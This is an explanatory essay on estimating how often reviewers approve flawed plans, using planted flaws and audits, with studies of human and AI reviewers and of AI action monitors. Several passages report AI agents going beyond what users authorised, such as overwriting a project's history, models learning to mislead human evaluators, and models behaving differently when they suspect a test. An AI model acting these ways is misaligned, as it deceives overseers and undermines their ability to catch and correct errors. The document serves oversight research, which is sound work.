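# Estimating How Often Reviewers Approve Bad Plans, with Planted Flaws and Audits

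## Plan review and the error rates that describe it

In plan review, one party proposes a course of action and another approves or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Building departments review drawings this way, ethics boards review trial protocols, and software teams review changes to code. A reviewer can also check a plan written by an AI system before people or programs carry it out. Reviewers make mistakes, so they approve some bad plans. These are difficult to count because they look just like good plans at the moment of approval.

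Plan review involves three parties. The planner, a person or an AI system, generates candidate plans and submits one or more of them. The reviewer, who may be a person, an AI system or some combination, approves or rejects each submitted plan. The executor carries out the approved plans and takes no part in the decision to approve them.

### Where the division of roles comes from

For AI, the usual source is Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model*, which divides work among several systems instead of picturing advanced AI as a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. Generative models (such as large language models, which produce many varied outputs from a prompt) propose plans. A diverse set of critics helps select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a budget and a schedule. A sequel of March 2023, *Role Architectures*,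 leaves the final choice to people, with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options. The sequel assumes that models usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes, which is why the work proceeds in small steps with repeated review.

The reviewer in this scheme judges the plan, not the thinking behind it. Drexler has argued in a comment that interpretability matters more for proposals than for the processes that develop them. He allows that people may be able to interpret plans only "with caveats", and he suggests treating poorly explained plans as good candidates for rejection. That rule does not help with plans that are clear and well argued but wrong.

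A reviewer can miss such a plan because they know less than the planner. The model doesn't require this, since Drexler notes that dividing the labour does not mean dividing the competence, and a critic can be as capable as the planner. But where a person makes the final decision, that person's knowledge limits the review. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list ways this could go wrong when AI systems do AI research. The results may use mathematics that the reviewers don't know. AI errors may be harder to notice than human ones, and people who have stopped doing the hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors. There may also be more work than people have time to check. Chan and colleagues raise these as possibilities and did not measure them. They add that more capable systems might make fewer errors. A better planner could therefore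 submit fewer bad plans while each bad one becomes harder to catch, and a single error rate can't describe both changes.

### Four rates and how they fit together

A bad plan is one that the reviewer should have rejected by the standard that the review exists to enforce. Four shares then describe the review (the vertical bar means "given that"):

- **b**, the base rate: the share of submitted plans that are bad before any review.
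- **m**, the miss rate: the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves, P(approved | bad).
- **a**: the share of good plans that the reviewer approves, P(approved | good).
- **q**, the bad-among-approved rate: the share of approved plans that are bad, P(bad | approved).

Both m and q are calculated from the number of bad plans that reviewers approved. The rate m divides that number by the total number of bad plans, and q divides it by the total number of approved plans.

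The link between them takes two steps. Bad plans make up a share b of everything submitted and the reviewer approves a fraction m of them, so bad approvals are bm of the total. Good plans make up 1 − b and the reviewer approves a fraction a of those, which adds (1 − b)a. Dividing bad approvals by all approvals gives

q = bm / (bm + (1 − b)a)

which is Bayes' rule applied to an approval.

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, 10% of them bad, to a reviewer with m = 20% and a = 90%. The reviewer approves 20 of the 100 bad plans and 810 of the 900 good ones, so q is 20/830, or about 2.4%. If a worse planner submits 1,000 plans, 40% of them bad, the same reviewer approves 80 bad plans and 540 good ones. q rises to about 13%, even though m and a haven't changed.

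| b | m | a | Bad plans approved | Good plans approved | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 20% | 90% | 80 | 540 | 12.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 10 | 891 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 20 | 450 | 4.3% |

In the row with b = 1%, the reviewer approves every bad plan, yet only 1.1% of the approved plans are bad because so few bad plans were submitted. An organisation that looked only at q would rate this reviewer above the one who catches four bad plans in five. In the last row, the reviewer rejects more good plans. The number of bad approvals stays at 20, but q nearly doubles because fewer plans are approved overall. Working out m from q, or q from m, therefore requires knowing both a and b.

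*Odds Law* (2026) states the same relation in a form that is easier to calculate mentally. Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by a/m. For the reviewer in the example, a/m is 4.5, which is the most that one review can improve the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 40.5 to 1, and odds of 1.5 to 1 become 6.75 to 1.

Moving from the first row of the table to the second assumes that m and a stay the same when the planner changes, which may be false. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 21 AI models judge answers to problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to pass a wrong answer when it came from themselves or from a model of the same family, and slightly less likely when it came from another family. These results suggest that the two rates depend on whose answers are being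 judged, although the paper describes them as properties of the verifier in isolation. The answers were exam-style, with known solutions, so the size of the effect may not hold for plans, but I expect a reviewer's miss rate to depend on the planner too. The miss rate can also change with the kind of work, and the model in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lets both rates vary from task to task.

### Which method measures which rate

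To estimate m, the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves, a tester puts known flaws into plans, submits the plans and counts the approvals. All of these plans are bad, so the fraction approved estimates m. It gives no information about b, because the tester decided how many flaws to plant.

To estimate q, an auditor draws a random sample of plans that the reviewer has approved and checks them more thoroughly. The auditor never sees the bad plans that the reviewer stopped, so the audit can't show whether few bad plans were approved because the reviewer caught them or because the planner wrote few. In an adversarial test, someone deliberately tries to get a bad plan approved. This also gives a miss rate, but only for bad plans designed to get past the reviewer.

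Chan and colleagues propose one metric of each kind for AI companies. Their "oversight red-teaming" metric is the percentage of deliberately subversive actions that a company's oversight catches in a controlled experiment. This percentage is 1 − m for sabotage. Their "oversight effectiveness retrospectives" measure the share of AI-generated outputs with defects, broken down by how much review each output received. For outputs that passed review, that share is q. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of both metrics as low to moderate.

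The two methods are linked because m can be calculated from q. Multiplying q by the share of submissions that the reviewer approved gives bm, the share of all submitted plans that are both bad and approved. In the example, that is 2.4% of 83%, or 2%. Dividing bm by b gives m. To learn b, somebody has to check a sample of the rejected plans as well. Of the 170 rejected plans in the example, 80 are bad.

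### The two meanings of "false positive rate"

Papers on AI verifiers mostly call m the "false positive rate", where a positive is an approval and a false positive is an approval of something bad. Lu and colleagues use the term this way. So does *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had a few minutes to judge the work of language models. Wen and colleagues distinguish this rate from the overall error rate, which also counts correct outputs that people rejected. In one of their question-answering experiments, before the extra training under study, evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers and misjudged 40.8% of answers overall. The 46.7% covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training. Each question had two options, so guessing would have given about 50%. Only the definitions carry over to plans,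 not these percentages.

Other papers use "false positive rate" for q, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both m and q. Its formal section defines the rate as the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer, which is m. Its table of "False-Positive Rates" reports q, the share of verifier-approved mathematics answers that human experts then judged wrong. That share was 28% in the easiest group of problems. A reader who mistook it for a miss rate would conclude, without support from the experiment, that the verifier catches 72% of wrong answers.

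The positive and negative labels are also sometimes reversed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, treats a reported flaw as the positive, so a false positive is an unfounded objection to sound work and a false negative is a missed error. Medical screening uses the same convention, with disease in place of the flaw.

Other papers use different names for these rates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses completeness for a and soundness for 1 − m. *E-valuator* (2025) calls 1 − a the false alarm rate. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), a paper on robotic inspection, uses "false-accept probability" for bm.

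| Rate | Other names |
|---|---|
| m | false positive rate; false-acceptance rate; 1 − soundness; false negative rate, where a "positive" is a detected flaw |
| a | true positive rate; completeness; 1 − false alarm rate |
| q | 1 − precision; "false positive rate" in some tables of results |
| bm | joint false-accept probability |

It is safer to identify an error rate by its denominator than by its label. Confidence scores need the same care. If a reviewer's scores are well calibrated, 90% of the plans scored at 90% turn out to be good. Like q, that figure is conditional on the reviewer's verdict. *E-valuator* includes a worked example in which rejecting everything below a fixed calibrated score fails to hold the false alarm rate to its target, because the score doesn't account for the base rate.

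### What it takes to call a plan bad

Calculating any of the four rates requires knowing which plans are bad. Testers know that a plan is bad when they have planted a flaw in it. This is the most reliable label available, but it covers only the flaws that someone thought to plant. Plans labeled sound in the same test may also contain native flaws, which arose in the ordinary course of work, and a reviewer who correctly rejects one of these plans will appear to have made a mistake.

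Outcomes are another basis for judging whether a plan was bad, but luck can make a sound plan fail or a reckless one succeed. A rejected plan usually has no outcome, because nobody carried it out, so q is far easier than m to estimate from outcomes. Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. Chan and colleagues think that defects are fairly easy to define for code, but that reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that some defects in papers come to light only long after publication.

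That leaves the judgement of someone better informed than the reviewer, with more time or better tools. Wen and colleagues could rely on such judgement because their tasks came with strong answer keys. Panels of three to five readers with no time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, while the evaluators in the experiment had three minutes each. The programs had to pass an average of 34 automated tests, while evaluators in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. A plan for a year-long project rarely comes with a comparable answer key.

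The experiment by Rao and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge matters. For the easiest group of problems, three mathematicians with doctorates judged 28% of a sample of approved answers wrong. Two AI judges, working on larger samples from the same group, put the figure at 11.8% and 6.7%. If the mathematicians were right, an audit run by either AI judge would have missed more than half of the bad approvals. Each answer went to only one mathematician, however, so we don't know how often they would have agreed with each other. Some of the gap may come from a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that both the reviewer and the auditor tend to miss. *Theorist Toolbox* describes the extreme case, in which the proposer and verifier both accept a flawed lemma, which would then pass through the whole procedure undetected.

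Unselected plans come from a planner's ordinary output, without regard to how they would fare in review. Selected plans are those that a planner or someone else has picked from many candidates, using a rule related to the reviewer's verdict. A miss rate measured on unselected plans may not hold for selected ones.

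## How planted flaws are used to estimate a miss rate

Nobody can directly count the native flaws that a reviewer misses, so testers plant flaws to estimate how many there are. If the reviewer misses a quarter of the planted flaws, the tester infers that the reviewer also misses about a quarter of the native ones. Most of the method's difficulty is in making that inference.

### From radar screens to software

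Software engineers took the idea of planting flaws from air defence. Operators of SAGE, a Cold War American air-defence system, watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch, looking for unidentified aircraft that hardly ever came. Performance tests showed that the operators needed some artificial aircraft to stay alert. Because the system generated these aircraft, it could also score each operator's response to them.

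Around 1970, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg suggested doing the same to programmers and called it "bebugging". A system would put random errors into a program, hide their locations and track how quickly the programmer removed them. Weinberg cared mostly about training and motivation, since programmers who know their code contains planted errors have less reason to be overconfident. He conceded that artificial bugs imitate real bugs less well than artificial signals imitate aircraft, and this is still the method's main weakness.

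Harlan Mills of IBM turned the idea into a way of counting faults in a 1972 report, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults, and the others look for faults of any origin. The share of inserted faults they find estimates the share of all faults they find. Engineers call this method error seeding or fault seeding.

### The estimator

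Let S be the number of planted flaws, s the number of planted flaws that the reviewer finds, and u the number of native flaws that the reviewer finds. The total number of native flaws, N, is unknown. Mills's method assumes that the reviewer finds the same share of both kinds, so that s/S = u/N. Solving for N gives

N = uS / s

Subtracting the u flaws already found leaves u(S − s)/s native flaws still in place. The miss rate is (S − s)/S.

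Suppose a tester plants 20 flaws and the reviewer finds 15 of them, along with 30 native flaws. The reviewer missed 5 of the 20 planted flaws, so the estimated miss rate is 25%. The estimated total of native flaws is 30 × 20/15 = 40, which leaves 10 that the reviewer didn't find.

Without the planted flaws, the 30 finds could be 30 out of 40 from a careful reviewer or 30 out of 300 from a careless one. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, liken this to estimating both the number of trials and the chance of success from a count of successes. Planted flaws provide separate information about the chance of success, which here is the chance that the reviewer finds a flaw.

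Mills's testers put many faults into one program, but a plan reviewer usually gives one verdict on a whole plan, so the number of flaws in a plan affects how often it is approved. If a reviewer misses each flaw 25% of the time, independently, and rejects a plan on finding any flaw, a plan with one flaw passes 25% of the time and a plan with two passes about 6% of the time. Planting one flaw in each otherwise sound plan makes the share of flaws missed equal to the share of bad plans approved.

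With one flaw per plan, the formula also yields the number of bad approvals. Suppose that in a month the reviewer rejected u = 30 natively bad plans and approved 5 of 20 planted ones. The reviewer then probably approved about 10 natively bad plans that month. If the reviewer approved 500 ordinary plans in total, q is about 2%. This calculation works only if somebody confirms that the 30 rejected plans were bad.

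### How many planted flaws are enough

Twenty planted flaws give a very rough estimate of the miss rate. For 5 misses out of 20, the exact binomial 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. In the table, the observed miss rate stays at 25% while the number of planted flaws increases. The last column applies each interval to a reviewer who has found 30 native flaws, ignoring chance variation in that 30.

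| Planted | Missed | Exact 95% interval for the miss rate | Native flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 9% to 49% | 3 to 29 |
| 40 | 10 | 13% to 41% | 4 to 21 |
| 100 | 25 | 17% to 35% | 6 to 16 |
| 200 | 50 | 19% to 32% | 7 to 14 |
| 400 | 100 | 21% to 30% | 8 to 13 |

Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many flaws. About 100 flaws are enough to distinguish a reviewer who misses a quarter of bad plans from one who misses half, but not from one who misses a third. The intervals also assume independent trials, and showing the same AI reviewer 100 copies of one flaw is closer to running one trial than 100.

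Showing that a miss rate is very low takes more planted flaws than people tend to expect. A reviewer who misses 5% of flaws has about a 1 in 20 chance of catching 59 in a row, so a reviewer has to catch at least 59 planted flaws without a miss to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more takes 299 catches without a miss.

Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives a related rule for claiming that a program has no faults left. If testers plant ten faults and find all ten without finding a native one, the confidence is 10/11, or 91%. For a contract requiring 98% confidence, testers would have to plant 49 faults. If the program had one native fault, as easy to find as the ten planted ones, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of being found last. The 91% is therefore the chance that the search would have exposed a single native fault if there had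 been one. Pfleeger describes it as the probability that the program is free of faults, which is not strictly correct.

Planting more flaws does not always help. Lloyd and colleagues found that when testers correct each fault as they find it, and find about two thirds of the faults, planted faults do not make the estimated total more precise once the resources used for each detection are counted. When testing finds only a small share, a few planted faults greatly improve the estimate. This result applies to estimating the number of faults in a program, whereas an organisation that wants to know how good its reviewer is needs planted flaws in both cases.

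### When planted flaws are easier to find

The estimator relies on the reviewer finding planted and native flaws equally easily. In the earlier example, the reviewer found 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 native flaws. If there were really 100 native flaws, the reviewer would have caught only 30% of them, compared with 75% of the planted flaws. The formula would still estimate that 10 native flaws remained and that the miss rate was 25%, when 70 remained and the true miss rate was 70%.

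The data contain no sign of this error, and a larger sample makes it more misleading by narrowing the interval around the wrong value. With 400 planted flaws, the interval would be 21% to 30%, which excludes the true miss rate by a wide margin. If the planted flaws are instead harder to find than the native ones, the estimate overstates the reviewer's miss rate.

Lloyd and colleagues suggest sorting faults into more uniform groups when they may not all be equally easy to find. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of arithmetic errors and 60% of missing steps. A tester who plants equal numbers of each will report a miss rate of 35%. If native flaws are 20% arithmetic errors and 80% missing steps, the reviewer's miss rate on them is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60%, or 50%. Weighting each group by its share of native flaws corrects for this difference in mix, but planted and native flaws must still be equally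 easy to find within each group.

Lloyd and colleagues also report that estimators work satisfactorily when the two kinds of fault differ in detectability by a known, constant ratio. In the example with 100 native flaws, if the reviewer is known to catch native flaws 0.4 times as often as planted ones, multiplying 75% by 0.4 gives the true catch rate of 30%. Learning that ratio requires a set of native flaws identified by other means, and anyone with such a set can measure the miss rate on it directly.

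### Whether software mutants behave like real faults

Software researchers have tested the assumption through mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or" in a condition. Each changed version is called a mutant. A suite of automated tests acts as the reviewer, and it catches a mutant if at least one test fails. Developers judge the suite by the share of mutants it catches, which assumes that a suite that catches mutants will also catch real faults.

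Andrews (2005) compared planted faults with real ones, using programs with known faults and large pools of tests, and concluded that mutants were similar to real faults. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) infers from this that hand-planted faults can make a test suite look worse than it is. So whether planted flaws overstate or understate the miss rate depends on who plants them and how.

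*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger comparison, using 357 real faults from five open-source applications totaling 321,000 lines of code. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. This correlation held after controlling for how much code each suite ran, which was necessary because a suite that runs more code will catch more of both.

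The Mills estimator requires more than a correlation. Suppose one suite catches 60% of mutants and 30% of real faults, and another catches 80% and 50%. Mutant detection rates would rank the two suites correctly but understate both miss rates by 30 percentage points. If the same is true of plan review, planted flaws would be more trustworthy for comparing two reviewers, or one reviewer before and after training, than for estimating how many bad plans a reviewer approves.

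Later work also found faults that mutants don't represent. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) cites earlier studies in which about 27% of real faults were not coupled to commonly generated mutants, and typical real faults were more complex than mutants. A fault is coupled to a mutant, roughly, if tests that catch the mutant also catch the fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* used a stricter scale, based on how many tests fail and why. About 10% of its 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to one of the 144 real faults, and about half of those faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reported that no earlier work had systematically examined how well mutants represent real faults in machine-learning software.

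These percentages don't apply to plan review, because a test suite compares a program's output with an expected value, while a reviewer reads a plan and forms a judgement. They are still a reason for caution. Simple artificial faults leave out a sizeable share of real faults even in software, where faults are easier to define and reproduce than flaws in plans.

### Planted and natural flaws in AI review

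*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an AI critic that OpenAI had trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The evaluation used two sets of flawed code. In one set, paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The other set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a human rater had pointed out. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

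This does not show that inserted bugs are harder to find than natural ones in general. The comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the ones that are hardest to find. OpenAI also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. The rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it. Both the selection of natural bugs and this rule made the inserted bugs harder to find relative to the natural ones. McAleese and colleagues name the difference between inserted bugs and natural errors as a key limitation.

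A more recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has an "auto mode" in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system. A company that relied on the synthetic figure would have estimated the miss rate at about a third of the rate for the real overeager actions.

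The difference is probably not due to chance, although 52 cases is a small sample. If the 17% represents 9 misses, its exact confidence interval is about 8% to 30%, compared with about 4% to 7% for the synthetic attempts. But the two sets differ in the type of violation as well as in origin, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from planting. The real cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. As with OpenAI's natural bugs, this leaves out actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate on real violations could be higher than 17%.

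The reasons for the misses are more informative than the gap. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the agent took this to cover overwriting the project's history. A synthetic attempt to leak data probably contains little of this partial consent. If native flaws get through because their context makes them look acceptable, a tester who plants flaws without that context will underestimate the miss rate.

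OpenAI's comparable system, Auto-review, approves or denies actions that its Codex coding agent tries to take outside a restricted environment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the system missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. They used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. They give no miss rate for real dangerous actions, so their results can't test the assumption either. But the gap between the two rates shows how much an overall miss rate would depend on the mix of planted cases.

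These systems judge single actions, which are shorter and more concrete than plans. A convincing test for plans would compare how often the same reviewer misses planted and native flaws of the same type and severity. The native flaws would have to be identified by some means other than a reviewer noticing them, such as failures after execution.

### Choosing and making the flaws

A planting programme starts from the standard that the review enforces, because approving a plan with a planted flaw counts as a miss only if the reviewer should have rejected it. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to Auto-review's prompt-injection test, the share of cases that the system caught fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. The system had allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed, so loose labels accounted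 for some of the apparent misses. Before a test begins, a second person should confirm that each altered plan deserves rejection and that the original deserved approval.

Testers can start from records of past flaws when choosing which types to plant. Pfleeger recommends this for software but warns that it helps only an organisation that has built similar systems before, and that projects which look alike can differ in unexpected ways. She also describes an IBM classification scheme in which every fault belongs to exactly one category and any two developers should assign it to the same one. Developers also note whether something is incorrect or missing. Planting programmes need both kinds because a reviewer can question a wrong number on the page, but nothing on the page shows that a safety check is missing. Records list only flaws that somebody found, so a programme based on them won't cover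 a shared blind spot.

The test plan should record the severity of each planted flaw so that the miss rate can be reported separately for each level. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches every trivial flaw but only half of the dangerous ones can still have a low overall miss rate. Reporting by severity requires enough planted flaws at each level to give a usable interval.

Editing a real plan is usually better than writing a bad one from scratch, because the rest of the plan stays ordinary. The edit can still leave traces. If a tester changes a budget in one paragraph and forgets the total three pages later, the reviewer may catch the inconsistency instead of the flaw. AI reviewers may pick up subtler signs. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size.

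Testers should also keep planted flaws that the reviewer finds easily. OpenAI's contractors had good reason to look for difficult bugs, since they were producing training data. But when the aim is to estimate the ordinary miss rate, dropping flaws because the reviewer caught them raises the measured rate and turns the exercise into an adversarial test. Including flaws written to defeat the reviewer has the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a miss rate on synthetic attacks of that kind and cautions readers not to take it as the miss rate on real traffic.

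### Hiding the test and limiting its size

Reviewers who recognise a test may work more carefully than usual, so planted plans should arrive through the same channel, in the same format and at the same times as other plans. Airport screening in the United States uses a similar method, called Threat Image Projection. The Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images and records how often the screeners spot them. Screeners know about the programme but not which bag will show the next fake weapon.

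Proficiency tests for clinical laboratories hide less from the people being tested. American regulators require laboratories to process samples from a testing programme alongside samples from patients. The programme keeps the correct results secret, but staff can usually tell which samples are tests. Such a test is good evidence of whether a laboratory can get the right result, but weaker evidence of how often it does so in routine work.

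Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite both programmes as precedents for planting flaws in the work of AI agents inside AI companies. They add that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The programmes' procedures apply to plan review better than their results do. People agree on what counts as a weapon in a bag or a substance in a blood sample, and a screener decides in seconds, whereas a plan may take hours to read and experts may disagree about it.

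In its 2026 study of permission prompts, Anthropic only partly disclosed the test to participants. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people approving commands on their own machines.

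One planted flaw per session is a sensible limit. Planting flaws too often changes what the reviewer expects, and how rare flaws are affects how often reviewers catch them. It also takes time away from real plans. But a low planting rate makes the test slow. If one plan in every hundred has a planted flaw, a tester needs 10,000 plans to plant 100 flaws. A reviewer who handles 50 plans a day would need 200 working days to review them. Ten reviewers would need only 20 days, but their average miss rate could hide one very poor reviewer.

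The artificial aircraft used to measure SAGE operators' performance also improved it by keeping them alert. For the same reason, a miss rate measured while flaws are being planted may not hold after the planting stops.

### Recording flaws and keeping them out of execution

For each planted flaw, the tester needs a record of the original plan, the change, its type and severity, the reviewer's verdict and the reason the reviewer gave. Neither the reviewer nor the planner should have access to this record during the test. OpenAI's contractors wrote an explanation of each bug when they inserted it, as if they had found it in review, which later let raters check whether a critique had caught that bug.

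Planting a flaw in a plan is dangerous because a reviewer may approve the plan, and the next step is to carry it out. The safest design never creates an executable version of the flawed plan. Threat Image Projection shows a weapon on the screen without putting one in the bag. Anthropic's study changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did not run it. For plans, a tester can show the reviewer an altered copy and withhold the original from the executor. After the verdict, the tester reveals the planted flaw and the reviewer judges the original, which nobody has reviewed yet. If the record of the planted flaw is lost or the reveal step fails, the plan should stay blocked.

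When several checks run in sequence, what the test measures depends on where the flaws are planted. Suppose an AI monitor misses 20% of flaws and passes only the items it flags to human reviewers, who wrongly clear half of the flaws they see. The whole process then misses 20% + 80% × 50%, or 60%, of flaws. A tester who planted flaws only among the flagged items would report 50%, and one who tested only the monitor would report 20%. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all AI agent activity and counting those that neither the monitors nor the reviewers catch. They write that companies have begun testing their monitors this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who check what the monitors flag.

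Planting flaws across the whole process also reveals work that never reaches a reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because users can inspect and undo them later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks, reports a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, in particular because of these edits. Its tasks differed from Anthropic's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

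### Counting false alarms on clean plans

A reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, so the test also needs clean plans to estimate a, the share of good plans that the reviewer approves. Anthropic's classifier shows the trade-off between the two rates. Its first stage is a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and its second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage raised the miss rate to 17%, which would make the system look worse if judged by misses alone, but it cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%.

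Clean plans should go through the same handling as plans with planted flaws, including any harmless edits, so that a reviewer can't score well by detecting edits. Clean plans may contain native flaws that the tester overlooked, so someone has to examine each apparent false alarm before counting it.

The reviewer's stated reason matters for planted plans too. A reviewer who rejects a planted plan over an imaginary problem, without mentioning the planted flaw, has stopped the plan without finding the flaw. McAleese and colleagues asked raters separately whether a critique included the known bug and whether it contained invented ones, and found that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A planting programme can likewise track two measures. The share of planted plans approved gives the miss rate m of the review as it actually operates, and the share of planted flaws correctly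 identified shows how much of that result came from understanding the plan.

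## What planted-flaw experiments have found about human and AI reviewers

Most published experiments with planted flaws report the share of flaws that reviewers found, but few report the reviewers' verdict on the whole document. The two results can differ widely when a document contains several flaws. Most experiments used papers, reports or code, so their percentages don't transfer directly to plans.

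### Scientific peer reviewers

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised controlled trials, then sent the reports to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. According to Del Mar and Hoffmann's *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (2015), the journal asked 607 reviewers to take part. Houghton's *Keep calm and carry on* (2022) reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report and found an average of 2.58 to 3.05 of its nine major errors. They missed 66% to 71% of the major errors and about 80% of the minor ones. Training in peer review made no significant difference.

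These figures overstate how often such a paper would get through. If reviewers missed each major error independently at those rates, only 2% to 5% would miss all nine. The true share was probably higher, because the misses weren't independent. Independent misses would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 errors per reviewer, and Houghton reports 1.8 to 1.9. Some reviewers found many errors and others found hardly any. Part of that spread arose because some reviewers recommended rejection before they had found everything. Others may not have known the methods of randomised trials well. All the reviewers worked in the UK.

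An earlier trial at the same journal had a similar result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight errors in one paper, and reviewers found about two on average. The trial tested two changes, hiding the authors' identities from reviewers and requiring reviewers to sign their reports, and neither helped them find more errors.

Baxt and colleagues (1998) also recorded verdicts. They wrote a fictitious report of a drug trial, planted ten major errors in it and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Yet of the 199 who made a recommendation, only 15 advised accepting the paper, while 67 asked for revisions and 117 advised rejection. The miss rate is about 8% if only acceptances count as approvals, and 41% if requests for revision count too. A plan review that allows "approve with changes"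 has the same ambiguity, so a tester has to decide beforehand which verdicts count as approval.

The share of individual flaws missed is the more relevant figure for a plan with one fatal flaw. But journal reviewers work under different conditions from people who approve plans. They advise an editor, who makes the decision, and they judge completed work.

### People approving drafts written by AI

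*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to plan review. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians answered patient messages, starting from AI-written drafts that they could edit or send unchanged. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits.

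Sending a draft unedited is an approval, so this result is close to a miss rate. It is a minimum, because a physician could edit a draft and still leave the error in. The main limits are that the study used few physicians and few flaws, and that it was a simulation, so no patient would have suffered from a careless reply. A short message also takes much less time to check than a plan.

A 2026 Anthropic trial on judgement calls in research, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, covertly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour. Pistillo and colleagues report that people chose that option 86% of the time. The favoured option was not necessarily a bad one, so the 86% is the rate at which people went along with the agent, not a miss rate. It does suggest that a person's approval may add little independent judgement when an AI system has prepared the options.

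### AI reviewers reading papers and proposals

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The errors came from a taxonomy of 62 types, including problems with statistics, measurement and causal claims. Litvak changed text to plant some errors and deleted text to plant others. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Another AI model then judged which of each system's comments matched a planted error.

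The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. If we treat the errors as independent trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the best system's detection rate is 61% to 80%, so small differences between systems could easily be due to chance. The table shows results for six of the eleven systems.

| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
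| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink (commercial review tool) | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial review tool) | 30 | 125 |

Systems that caught more errors generally wrote more comments. The best one made about 51 comments per paper, and most of them matched no planted error. Nobody checked whether those comments were false alarms or identified native flaws in the original papers, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a, the share of good papers that a system would approve.

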